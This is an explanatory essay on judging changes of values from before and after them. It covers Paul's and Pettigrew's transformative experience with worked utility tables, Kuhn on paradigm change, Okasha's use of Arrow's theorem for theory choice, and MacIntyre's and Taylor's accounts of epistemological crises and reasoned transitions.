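# Transformative experience and judging a change of values from before or after it

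## What it means to judge a change of values from before and after

A transformative experience both teaches a person something she could not have known without it and changes her core preferences, the preferences and aims around which she organises her life. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this sense in 2014. Parenthood is Paul's standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists others, including religious conversion, war and the gain or loss of a sense. Such experiences make it hard to say whether a change was for the better, because the person judges it by one set of values beforehand and another afterwards. She may see a loss beforehand and none afterwards. Philosophers of science faced a similar difficulty in the 1960s with revolutions in which scientists changed their standards for judging theories.

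In an invented case, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. A utility is a number for how much she values an outcome at a given time. She now gives a child-free life a utility of 8 and life as a parent a utility of 4. If she has the child, her values will change, and she will give parenthood 10 and the child-free life 2. If she does not, her values will stay the same. She knows all this before she decides.

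| Her values | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 8 | 4 |
| After becoming a parent | 2 | 10 |
| After staying child-free | 8 | 4 |

With the values and knowledge she has before the change, she rates the child-free life 8 and parenthood 4. With those she would have as a parent, she would rate parenthood 10 and the child-free life 2. Each standpoint favours the life that goes with it, so she will look back and think she chose well whichever life she picks, and her later approval therefore doesn't help her choose.

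People face choices like this. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) reported struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew disliked the prospect of less time with friends, but had seen some friends and colleagues come to value time with a new child more than time with friends. Emigration may be similar. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

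### What the numbers mean

A person's values are what she cares about, and how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's own evaluation of one thing relative to another. When the woman prefers the child-free life to parenthood, she is not claiming that it is better for people in general. Utilities are numbers that represent such rankings.

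Most choices have uncertain results. Economists and philosophers evaluate such choices by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the woman would become a parent by adoption, and that three in four applications succeed. By her present values, applying has an expected utility of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 and not applying has a utility of 8, so she should not apply. By a parent's values, applying has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and not applying has a utility of 2, so she should apply.

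Under expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, the prospective parent must take the option with the highest expected utility. That is enough guidance in everyday cases. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, to use an example from Oxford University Press's OUPblog, can expect to care about staying dry as much in the rain as at the front door. The prospective parent can't expect her values to stay the same after she has a child. She can use the theory to find the best option under each set of utilities, but it has no rule for choosing which set to use.

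Decision theorists fix utilities by asking which gambles a person would accept, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between those utilities carry information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and setting Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would do just as well.

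This freedom makes it risky to compare utilities across people, and perhaps also across one person's earlier and later standpoints. If we halve the parent's utilities to 5 and 1, they still describe the same preferences, but the higher one is now less than 8. So the fact that 10 is more than 8 doesn't show that the woman should become a parent, unless there is some further reason to think that both numbers are on one scale. Pettigrew assumes a comparison of this kind in the case of Aneri, who is choosing between work as a conservation officer and work in the police. By her present values, she would find police work frustrating. But she expects police training to make her value conformity more, and the police job would then suit her new values very slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones.

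For the woman deciding whether to have a child, we assume that all four numbers are on one scale. Her standpoints would conflict even without this assumption, because the conflict depends only on how she ranks the options from each one.

### New means, weak will and new aims

A person's preferences can change while her aims stay the same. Someone who believes that fluoride prevents cavities will prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may drop that preference if she stops believing it, though she still wants healthy teeth. A change in her body can have the same effect. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a person who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety. He may be seeking physical pleasure at both ages, but the ride that once gave him a rush of adrenaline now makes him faint and tightens his chest. His younger and older selves don't disagree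 here, because at twenty he would also choose the train for his old age if he knew how a rollercoaster would feel at ninety.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, can explain many apparent changes of taste, including addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. If the same were true of parenthood, the woman's two rankings would reflect one constant aim, and she would face the ordinary problem of finding out which life serves it better.

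Pettigrew objects that it is unclear what constant aim the woman could have that counts against parenthood before the child arrives and in favour of it afterwards. "A fulfilling life" will not do if fulfilment means getting whatever she values at the time, because that only restates the change. Some direct evidence also suggests that preferences themselves change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites correlations between hormones and sexual behaviour and between blood sugar and eating. It adds that most people remember their tastes changing, and do not remember this as a correction of false beliefs. Stigler and Becker's approach is a useful check on hasty claims about new values, but it does not seem able to explain a case like the woman's.

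Weakness of will, or choosing against one's own better judgement, is a different matter. Pettigrew's example of temptation is a short break from work. At 1 p.m. he would most like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather stay off altogether than spend thirty. Once he has logged on, he wants the thirty. By 1:31 he has logged off and again ranks five minutes first and thirty last. His judgements before and after agree, and he disagrees with them only while he is online. That is presumably why hardly anyone minds if he installs an app that cuts him off after five minutes.

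The same device seems harder to justify when the change of values is permanent. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can sign up now for an irreversible scheme that will send 10% of his pension to effective charities. He would like to do so, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He will not later return to his old values and be glad that he bound himself. It also matters whether the person, thinking calmly, endorses the new ranking, since an addiction may last for decades while the addict wishes throughout to be rid of it. The woman who becomes a parent does endorse her new ranking. She has not given in to a temptation, and her 10 is as considered a judgement as her earlier 8.

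Paul argues separately that people cannot know what parenthood will be like for them before they become parents. If Paul is right, the woman could not have filled in the table, but the conflict would remain even if she could.

### Four patterns of approval

Here, a person approves of a change at a given time if, by the values she holds then, she ranks the life with the change above the life without it. She may or may not approve before the change, and may or may not approve after it, so there are four possible combinations.

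- She approves both before and after. Giang, in Pettigrew's book, values seriousness in everything, and wishes that he valued frivolity a little more. He could spend more time with his friend Gail, who gets the balance right, and let her rub off on him. He wants the change now, and there is no reason to expect that a more light-hearted Giang would want the old solemnity back.
- She rejects it both before and after. A sociable man gets the offer of a house in the suburbs and would rather keep his flat in town. If he moved, he would come to care more about quiet than about company, as his new neighbours do. But the house is under a flight path and the flat was on a back street, so he would still wish he had stayed.
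- She approves only before. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards above anything the book could reach, and she would wish she had never bothered.
- She approves only after. This is the woman's situation if she has the child, and probably Aneri's if she joins the police.

When a person judges the change the same way before and after it, they have no conflict to resolve. An outsider might still think both judgments are mistaken, as when someone longs to join a cult and is delighted to have joined, but that disagreement is between the outsider and the convert. The problem of whose values decide comes up in the two mixed patterns, where the person approves of the change from one standpoint and disapproves from the other.

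The mixed patterns differ in how the person feels afterwards. Suppose that, as in the woman's case, her values stay the same if she avoids the change. She then ends up content with either choice if she would approve of the change only afterwards, but regrets either choice if she approves of it only beforehand. If Cheragh leaves the novel unwritten, for example, she keeps her present standards and wishes she had written it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, poses the same puzzle about a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she does not. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* explains the reversal by saying that marriage would give her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage could not live up to, while single life would leave her with less exacting ones. In either mixed pattern, the person has no vantage point for comparing the two lives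 that does not depend on which life she goes on to lead.

### Whose values decide?

Philosophers have defended, or at least taken seriously, five kinds of answer.

- The earlier values decide, because they are the values the person has when she must choose.
- The later values decide, because the later person has to live with the result.
- A mixture decides, for instance a weighted average of the earlier and the later utilities.
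- A standard independent of both decides, such as what is in fact good for her, whatever she happens to value at the time.
- Nothing decides, because choices of this kind fall outside what rationality can settle.

Letting the later values decide does not by itself give a single verdict, because the woman's later values endorse whichever choice she makes. They favour having had the child by 10 to 2 if she has it, and having refrained by 8 to 4 if she does not. To get a single verdict, a defender of the later values has to explain why the parent's ranking should count and the child-free woman's should not.

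One possible independent standard is the woman's preference about which set of values to have, like the preference Giang has about his own preferences. Pettigrew replies that these higher-order preferences often change along with the rest. She now prefers her child-free values, but as a parent she would prefer a parent's values, so she would still have to decide which preference to follow. A standard that does not rest on her preferences would avoid this problem, but its defender would have to explain why it should govern her life if she cares about it neither before nor after becoming a parent.

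How convincing the other answers are depends on the example. In the OUPblog post, the writer imagines being offered a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when he turns eighty. If he went by his present values alone, he would pay a high price for it, and the money would be wasted because he would no longer care for the rides. He then imagines having to make a will that he can never change. He would now leave everything to a health charity working in very poor areas, but he half expects to drift to the political right with age, and he sees no reason to give full weight to a future self whose views he abhors.

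The will is the stronger example because it involves a real change of aims, and it counts against deciding entirely by the later values. The pass may involve only new means, like the rollercoaster, since someone who wants to enjoy himself at eighty already has a reason not to buy the pass.

It also suggests a compromise, in which future values count for less the further they are from present ones. The same writer recognizes that this rule is parochial. A person who followed it would never choose a path that she expected to change her values very much, even towards values she already considers perfectly reasonable. The woman does not abhor what parents care about, but she would still have to discount a parent's 10 just because a parent's values are so different from her own.

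## Kuhn on scientific revolutions that change the standards of judgement, from 1962

A profession can change the values it uses to judge its work, and its members then face a difficulty much like the prospective parent's. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) argues that this happens when scientists replace one major theory with another. Kuhn used "paradigm" for the set of theoretical beliefs and model achievements that guides research in a field. Most of the time, scientists solve puzzles within their paradigm and don't question it. But some puzzles remain unsolved, and when enough troublesome ones accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and start to consider rivals. A scientific revolution occurs when they replace their paradigm with an incompatible one.

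Kuhn argued that scientists who adopt a new paradigm accept new claims about what exists and also new standards for which problems a theory must solve and what counts as a solution. They learn a paradigm's theory, methods and standards together. When they have to choose between two paradigms, they can't simply apply the standards of their everyday research, because those standards come from one of the paradigms in dispute. Each side therefore argues for its paradigm partly by that paradigm's own standards, much as each of the prospective parent's two sets of values favours the life that goes with it. Kuhn compared this choice to a political revolution, in which the parties recognise no higher institution that could settle their dispute. In choosing between paradigms too, he wrote, there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

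### Standards, meanings and perceptions

Kuhn wrote that successive paradigms are often "incommensurable", a term from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, distinguishes three kinds of difference that Kuhn at first grouped under this term.

- The two sides may have different standards. They disagree about which problems a theory must solve, or about what a solution would look like, and they have no fixed common standard by which to compare their theories. This is methodological incommensurability.
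- They may mean different things by the same words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, followers of Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe, counted the sun as a planet but not the earth. Followers of Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre, did the opposite.
- They may see different things when they look at the same object. Where a Newtonian sees a pendulum, Kuhn thought, an Aristotelian saw a heavy body whose fall something was holding back.

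These differences need not go together. Two chemists could agree on the meaning of every word and still disagree about whether a theory of chemistry ought to explain why metals resemble one another. Kuhn later used "incommensurable" only for differences of meaning, and discussed standards under the heading of values. Standards matter most here because a change in them is a change in what scientists care about when they judge a theory.

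### Metals, gravity and lost explanations

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that combustible things contain a substance called phlogiston, which they give off as they burn. According to this theory, metals are compounds of phlogiston with different kinds of earth, and they resemble one another much more than their ores do because they all contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory was that burning things combine with oxygen from the air. It accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theorists had scarcely tried to explain, but it gave no reason why metals are alike.

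Both theories fitted experience well in one area and badly in another. Before Lavoisier, chemists regarded it as part of their job to explain why some substances are acidic, metallic or combustible. His theory left much of this unexplained, and his successors stopped regarding such explanations as part of their job. According to Kuhn, for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count a failure to explain the qualities of compounds against a theory.

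Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, it occurs when scientists after a revolution lack an explanation for something their predecessors thought they had explained. The winning chemists also stopped asking for the explanation, so they did not count its absence as a loss. Similarly, the prospective parent sees a loss beforehand and would see none afterwards.

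In the seventeenth century, the followers of Descartes wanted to explain everything in nature by the size, shape and motion of tiny particles that push one another. They rejected the older view that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. Molière mocked that kind of explanation with a doctor who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". Newton's gravity, an attraction between every pair of particles, seemed just as empty to them, and many rejected his theory for that reason. Newton and many of his successors put much effort into finding a mechanical cause for gravity, but none succeeded. But physicists could no longer work without his theory, and by the middle of the eighteenth century nearly all of them accepted attraction as a basic property of matter that needed no further cause.

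The Newtonians dropped a test partly because they had failed it, but the new standard also led to discoveries. Once researchers could speak of forces acting at a distance without being ridiculed, they recognised that a charged body can charge another without touching it. Benjamin Franklin used this to analyse the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. Chemists who believed in attractions between particular substances devised experiments that nobody had thought of before. A Cartesian could have repeated these experiments and seen the results while objecting to the explanations.

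Kuhn held that the physicists had changed their standards without raising or lowering them. Scientists later reversed the change. Einstein explained gravitational attraction in the twentieth century, which made the Cartesians' question respectable again. After the development of quantum mechanics, chemists explained the colours and other qualities of compounds. They did not bring back phlogiston, but they once again expected chemistry to explain such qualities, as the phlogiston theory had. By twentieth-century standards, then, nineteenth-century chemists had been missing something worth having, although they lacked nothing by their own standards.

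According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that a new theory may lose some of the old one's qualitative explanations but must keep nearly all of its power to solve quantitative problems. On this view, a revolution brings an overall gain in the number and significance of the puzzles that scientists can solve. The number is fairly easy to agree on, but the significance is harder because Kuhn also held that the two sides in a revolution disagree about which problems it matters most to have solved.

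### Persuasion and conversion

If the two sides have different standards, it is not obvious why anyone would change sides. In *The Resolution of Revolutions*, a later chapter of the same book, Kuhn pointed out that a new theory has usually solved only a few problems when its supporters first propose it, so hard-headed people who looked only at its record so far would seldom adopt it. The choice is about which paradigm should guide work on problems that neither has yet solved, so an early supporter needs some faith that the new one will succeed. Patton, in *Can Paradigm-Change be Rationally Justified?*, likewise takes Kuhn to mean that scientists develop new paradigms to solve new problems, not because experiments have falsified the old ones.

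Early supporters of a new theory may have odd reasons for accepting it. Kepler's sun worship helped make him a Copernican. But if they are competent, they improve the theory, and better arguments follow. The most persuasive arguments are often predictions of things nobody had suspected. Augustin Fresnel held that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson, at first an opponent, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a white spot in the middle of a circular disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Fresnel then showed that the spot exists, and French resistance to the wave theory collapsed.

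Kuhn thought such cases extremely rare. More often, scientists change sides a few at a time, for different reasons, until only a few elderly opponents remain. The chemist Joseph Priestley, for instance, defended phlogiston for longer than Kuhn considered reasonable, but Kuhn could find no point at which such resistance becomes illogical or unscientific.

Kuhn compared the change in each scientist's mind to a conversion, and to the sudden switch when someone sees a drawing as one thing and then as another. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, points to a passage Kuhn added in 1970, which says that good reasons can motivate a conversion and make it more likely but do not amount to one. A scientist may be able to translate a rival theory into familiar terms without thinking in the rival's terms. Beginning to think in those terms is like noticing that one has begun to think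 in a foreign language, and nobody can do it simply by deciding to. Edna Ullmann-Margalit later made a related argument about the frameworks people use to make life's biggest decisions.

### Irrationality and the five shared values

Critics objected that Kuhn's account left no room for reason. The philosopher Imre Lakatos said that Kuhn had made theory choice a matter of "mob psychology". Sankey sets out the problem in *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend*. If scientists get their standards from their paradigm, they can work rationally within it, but they have no neutral grounds for adopting it. What counts as rational then depends on the scientist's paradigm.

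Kuhn replied that incommensurable does not mean incomparable. The original geometrical case bears this out. No unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly, but the diagonal is certainly longer, by a factor of about 1.414. Kuhn said he had never doubted that scientists can compare successive theories, or that they need to when they choose between them. In 1977 Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five features that scientists on both sides of a dispute want a theory to have:

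- accuracy, or agreement with existing experiments and observations
- consistency, both with itself and with accepted theories about related matters
- scope, meaning consequences well beyond what the theory was designed to explain
- simplicity, or bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected
- fruitfulness, or leading scientists to new phenomena or new connections between known ones.

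Scientists can share all five values and still disagree, because they may interpret or weigh a value differently. Kuhn's main example was the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Accuracy did not decide it, since Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Ptolemy's system was clearly more consistent with the physics of the time, which required a stationary earth at the centre and explained how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly across the sky.

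Whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depended on what an astronomer meant by simplicity. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system. But to explain the broad features of the motions, such as why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle for each planet and Ptolemy needed two. This second sense of simplicity mattered to Kepler and Galileo, though it was not the most natural one for professional astronomers, who spent their time calculating positions. An astronomer who gave most weight to consistency with the physics of the time could reasonably have stayed with Ptolemy.

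In an earlier book, Kuhn had said that the first astronomers to choose between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's could go only by taste. McMullin thinks this understates the case for Copernicus. Astronomers had long known that Venus and Mercury always appear near the sun. Ptolemy had each of them move on a small circle, and he had to stipulate that the centre of that circle always lies on the line from the earth to the sun. Copernicus's system does not need this stipulation, because both planets go round the sun inside the earth's orbit. McMullin seems right that this was a reason to prefer Copernicus's system, and that a follower of Ptolemy could have understood it even if he gave it less weight than the objections from physics.

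### How far the values themselves change

In 1962 Kuhn wrote of "significant shifts" in the criteria that scientists use. By 1977 he was more cautious, and said that values such as accuracy, scope and fruitfulness are roughly permanent in science, provided that nobody specifies them too exactly. How scientists understand and weigh these values does change, but usually more slowly and by less than their theories do. Kuhn saw that his defence depended on this, because if scientists changed their values as quickly and completely as their theories, they could not use either to justify the other.

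McMullin adds that some revolutions go much deeper than others. When physicists discovered X-rays, they had to revise their expectations about some laboratory equipment, but they did not dispute how to test whether the rays were real. Priestley and Lavoisier seem to have judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, though they may have weighted them differently. This is compatible with Kuhn's account of Kuhn loss in chemistry, since Lavoisier's successors could drop a task from the subject without changing how they tested theories.

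The shift from Aristotle's physics to Newton's was the deepest of these revolutions. Over about a century and a half, it changed what scientists counted as evidence. Galileo relied on measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that Aristotelians thought illegitimate. But McMullin reads him as first attacking Aristotle's physics on its own terms, then offering an alternative whose advantages an Aristotelian might have come to admit. In his 1977 reply to Kuhn, Alasdair MacIntyre also looked for rationality in the transition itself. A small overlap in values may therefore be enough for a reasoned change in all the others.

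In notes for a 2011 University of Pittsburgh seminar, the philosopher John Norton objected to calling the five criteria "values". Different cultures choose different values, so the word suggests that scientists could just as well have chosen other criteria. But some of the criteria are plainly connected with truth. For instance, a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true. Norton complained that Kuhn never drew these connections, and that everything in Kuhn's essay would apply equally to a cult with stable values and lively disputes over doctrine.

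The comparison is only partly fair. Kuhn considered accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five, and a cult that gave it as much weight would have to abandon many of its doctrines. But Norton is right that Kuhn did not say why accuracy deserves that weight. Kuhn argued that later theories are better at solving puzzles, but denied that this makes them better pictures of what is really there. McMullin partly answers Norton by treating accurate prediction and explanation as aims that help define science, and arguing that scientists have learned from experience which other features of a theory serve those aims.

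### Can any rule combine the five values?

Kuhn held that there are many acceptable ways of weighing the five values, and that nothing singles out one as correct. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, considered the more worrying possibility that there is no acceptable way. He treated each value as a voter with a ranking of the rival theories, and asked how to combine the rankings into one. Here is an invented case with three values and three theories.

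| Value | Best theory | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose that one theory beats another if it does better on most of the values. Then A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. The results go round in a circle, and no theory comes out on top. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more theories to choose from, no rule that always gives a consistent overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

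- The rule works however the values happen to rank the theories.
- If one theory does better than another on every value, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single value always prevails. A rule would break this condition if, say, the simpler of two theories always won, however badly it did on everything else.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how the values rank those two, and not on how they rank any third theory.

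Each condition looks reasonable, but Okasha considered whether scientists could do without one of them. They could let accuracy always prevail and use the other values only to break ties. But data contain random errors, and a theory that fits the data perfectly also fits those errors, so it is not necessarily the best one. Scientists could also avoid the problem when they have only two theories to choose between, as in most of Kuhn's examples. They often have more, though, as when climate researchers compare models.

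Okasha thought the most attractive solution was to use more information than rankings contain, as the economist Amartya Sen had proposed for Arrow's original problem. A ranking does not show whether A is slightly or vastly more accurate than B, or whether a gain in accuracy is worth a given loss of simplicity. The prospective parent's case had the same gap, because nobody could compare her future 10 with her present 8 unless both were on one scale. With suitable comparisons across values, scientists could have a rule that met the other conditions, but it is not clear that they can put accuracy and simplicity on one scale in general. Philosophers are still looking for solutions that need less information. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) uses ordinal grades, which are ordered verdicts such as "good", "fair" and "poor".

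Kuhn's point that scientists read the values differently suggests another way to avoid the circle. Okasha dealt with ambiguity by splitting a value in two, so that simplicity becomes economy of mathematics and ease of calculation, and everyone must take both into account. But Kuhn thought that each scientist settles on her own reading. In the example, a scientist with a slightly different idea of scope might rank the theories A, C, B on that value. A would then beat B and C, B would beat C, and the circle would be gone. Three values can rank three theories in 216 ways, leaving ties aside. Only 12 of these produce a circle, and swapping two neighbouring theories in one ranking can break any of them. With more theories, one swap is not always enough.

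On Kuhn's view both interpretations were legitimate from the start, though reinterpreting a value just to escape a circle may seem too convenient. The larger difficulty is that another scientist might leave scope alone and rank the theories B, A, C on accuracy, which would also escape the circle but put B first and A last. So this reply to Okasha keeps each scientist's choice rational, and leads back to Kuhn's original position that two rational scientists with the same values may choose differently.

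### From a scientific community to one person

The history of chemistry suggests that a change can be for the better and still involve a loss that the winners fail to see. Lavoisier's successors had good reason to prefer his theory, but they were wrong, by the standards that chemists later adopted, to think that they didn't need to explain the qualities of substances. Similarly, a parent who no longer misses her old life may still have lost something of value when she gave it up.

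Kuhn's account of how scientists settle their disputes is harder to apply. During a revolution, people with the old standards can argue with people who hold the new ones. Their community can also spread its risks, because a few enthusiasts can develop the new theory while everyone else carries on with the old one. The prospective parent's earlier and later selves can't argue with each other, and she can't try out parenthood while also remaining childless.

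Scientists on opposite sides share much of their evidence. Priestley and Lavoisier could weigh the same substances, and Poisson could derive a prediction from a theory he rejected and then see it come true. Such evidence can bear on their dispute because both sides want a theory to agree with observation, whatever else they want from it. The prospective parent's standpoints before and after having a child may share no aim that would favour one life over the other. She and the parent she would become could both know exactly how much sleep she would lose and how often she would see her friends, and still disagree about which life is better.

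## MacIntyre and Taylor on judging the passage between two outlooks, 1977 to 1993

In 1977, partly in reply to Kuhn's account of changing standards, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre proposed that a person can examine the step from one outlook to another even when no neutral standard can settle which is better. Charles Taylor later extended the idea to moral disputes. Both argued that such a step can still be an improvement. Someone who has taken it may be able to explain her old outlook from the new one, though she could never have done the reverse.

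### Hamlet and the epistemological crisis

An epistemological crisis begins when a person discovers that she has badly misread her situation and no longer knows how to read it. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2006; first published 1977) starts with everyday cases. A man who thinks his employers value him highly is suddenly fired. Someone falls out of love and can't understand how she misjudged the other person so badly. The evidence had seemed to support one interpretation, and now it fits rival interpretations equally well.

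MacIntyre's main example is Hamlet, who comes home from university to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle. Hamlet could read these events as a revenge story like those in the Norse sagas, or as a power struggle of the kind Machiavelli described. He also has to decide whether to believe his mother, his friends or his father's ghost. He can't settle on an interpretation without knowing what to treat as evidence, which itself depends on the interpretation he chooses.

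Hamlet's trouble also affects his own conduct. *Epistemological Crises and Dramatic Narrative* (2006), a commentary on the essay, quotes MacIntyre's view that understanding what others are doing and acting intelligibly oneself are a single ability. Someone who loses this ability may seem mad to others, and in the extreme case is mad.

According to MacIntyre, a crisis ends when the person can tell a new story that covers both the events and her earlier reading of them. She has to explain how she could reasonably have held her old beliefs and how they misled her so badly. The man who lost his job might learn that his managers had praised everyone for months to keep the staff calm before selling the firm. He reasonably took their praise as a sign of esteem, because praise usually is one, but it misled him because the managers had a reason to fake it.

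Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* why MacIntyre asks for both parts. Replacing a false belief corrects only that belief. The person must also recover some trust in her own judgement, so she needs to know how it failed.

In *More about MacIntyre*, Corfield describes how MacIntyre contrasts Hamlet with Jane Austen's Emma. Emma finds that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position and adopts Mr Knightley's view as simply correct, whereas Hamlet's crisis calls the standards of truth themselves into question. MacIntyre thought that someone who has been through such a crisis may fail again, that she can claim only to have the best account so far, and that even her idea of what makes an account good may change.

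MacIntyre's own outlook changed more than once. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began as a Christian who held that religious belief was exempt from rational examination. By 1970 he had rejected that view as irrationalism, and he wrote as an atheist until the late 1970s. He then returned to Christianity without readopting that view. So a person can return to an outlook she once left and consistently regard both leaving and returning as gains.

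### When one tradition defeats another

MacIntyre applied the same idea to traditions, in which communities hand down beliefs and standards of reasoning and continue to argue about them. In the 1977 essay, a successful new theory lets people understand why they must reject or modify the old one, and why those who lacked the new theory could still find the old one credible. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), as Lutz reports, he set three requirements for resolving a tradition's crisis:

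- Its members must solve the problems that caused the crisis.
- They must explain why their former account was open to that kind of failure.
- They must show how the solution and the explanation fit into the tradition's longer history.

A tradition whose members manage all this has reformed itself. MacIntyre thought a rival could defeat a tradition whose members could not resolve the crisis with their own resources. The members would have to find that the rival solved their problems and explained, convincingly by their own standards, why they had failed to solve them. They would then have a reason to adopt the rival, even though this meant breaking with their past.

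On this account a tradition can be defeated only when it is in crisis, so two traditions in good order can meet without either giving way. Corfield recounts MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish community and the English plantation owners' community. This person speaks of Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, to the Irish and of Londonderry to the English. The English think they have acquired land that belonged to nobody, while the Irish think the English have seized land that nobody may own. The person understands both communities but can find no neutral position from which to judge between them.

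### Taylor's three arguments from transitions

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, a 1989 working paper published in a book in 1993, Taylor reports that students who discuss how to settle moral disputes soon ask for "criteria". These are considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. In a deep dispute, there may be no such considerations. Taylor proposes starting instead from what the other person already accepts, perhaps without having put it into words. He calls such arguments "ad hominem", though he doesn't mean personal attacks.

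Taylor also separates moral goals from ordinary wants. If he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, he no longer has a reason to have one. If he stopped caring about a moral goal, he would think this showed something wrong with him. The distinction matters for judging a change of values because a change in ordinary wants, such as losing a taste for ice cream, needs no justification.

Taylor describes three ways of arguing that the step from outlook X to outlook Y is a gain. None shows that Y is the final truth, since a third outlook may be better than both.

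One way is to show that Y explains the difficulties people had with X. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves unless something keeps moving it, so they had to find what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Philosophers at Padua looked for this cause without finding it. Under later theories of inertia, a moving body carries on unless something interferes, so the cannonball's continued motion needs no such cause. People who accepted inertia could also see why the search had failed. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of their rivals' work, and they already knew the cannonball was a problem for them.

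Taylor's next argument covers cases in which X has not failed by its own standards. He says that before Galileo, the study of nature was partly an attempt to find humanity's proper place in a meaningful order, so its followers had no reason to worry that they produced few useful devices. Galileo and his successors wanted the kind of understanding a mechanic has of an engine. If the two sides had debated before either had any results, neither could have won.

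But the older thinkers expected practical tinkering to yield only scattered and approximate findings, so they could not explain the later success of exact science and its technology. They also could not dismiss that success as irrelevant, because everyone who finds their way around the world already relies on a link between understanding things and being able to do things with them.

Taylor sees a similar pattern in the history of punishment. In the mid-eighteenth century, people still watched criminals being tortured to death in public. They already thought pain was bad, but many also believed that a terrible crime disturbed a cosmic order and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, they lost one of their main reasons for accepting so much suffering. This argument defends the new attitude well because the old one depended on a belief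 about the universe that could turn out to be false. It would not work against someone who simply cared less about pain.

In the boldest of the three arguments, Taylor thinks we can sometimes trust Y because we recognise the step from X to Y as the removal of an error. Normally we reason the other way, and conclude that the step was a gain because Y is better than X. Taylor gives three examples.

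- He walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow spots. He rubs his eyes, looks again carefully and sees that it really is there. He trusts the second look, however unlikely the elephant, because he knows how to get a better view of something.
- Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. When he realises that the two feelings are compatible, he becomes certain that he loves her.
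- Pete screams at his parents and is arrogant towards his younger siblings. He half-consciously believes that the family owes him more because he is the eldest. Once he recognises this belief he can't accept it, and he comes to think that his behaviour was unjustified.

Pete's values change as well as his opinions. A social worker could have helped him by suggesting this interpretation of his resentment for him to test against his own feelings.

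Taylor accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, especially between very different cultures. He also accepts that a gain in understanding can leave people worse off in some ways. Those who come to see their society as one among many possible ones may be less happy and lose something valuable that they had only while other ways of life were unthinkable to them. So even if one of his arguments succeeds, it doesn't settle whether the person is better off.

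### An insight and an indoctrination

Suppose that Martin hits his son for disobedience, as his own father hit him. He values obedience and takes the boy's silence at home for respect. He can't understand why the boy lies so much, and punishes him harder for it. One evening the boy flinches when Martin reaches across him for the salt. Martin realises that his son has been afraid of him, and remembers lying to his own father out of fear. He stops hitting the boy and comes to care more about his son's trust than about obedience.

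Martin can explain why he held his old outlook. Everyone he knew brought up children that way, and he confused fear with respect because a frightened child can be as quiet as a respectful one. He has now cleared up that confusion, and he understands the lies that had puzzled him. His change seems to pass MacIntyre's test, and it fits the first and third of Taylor's arguments.

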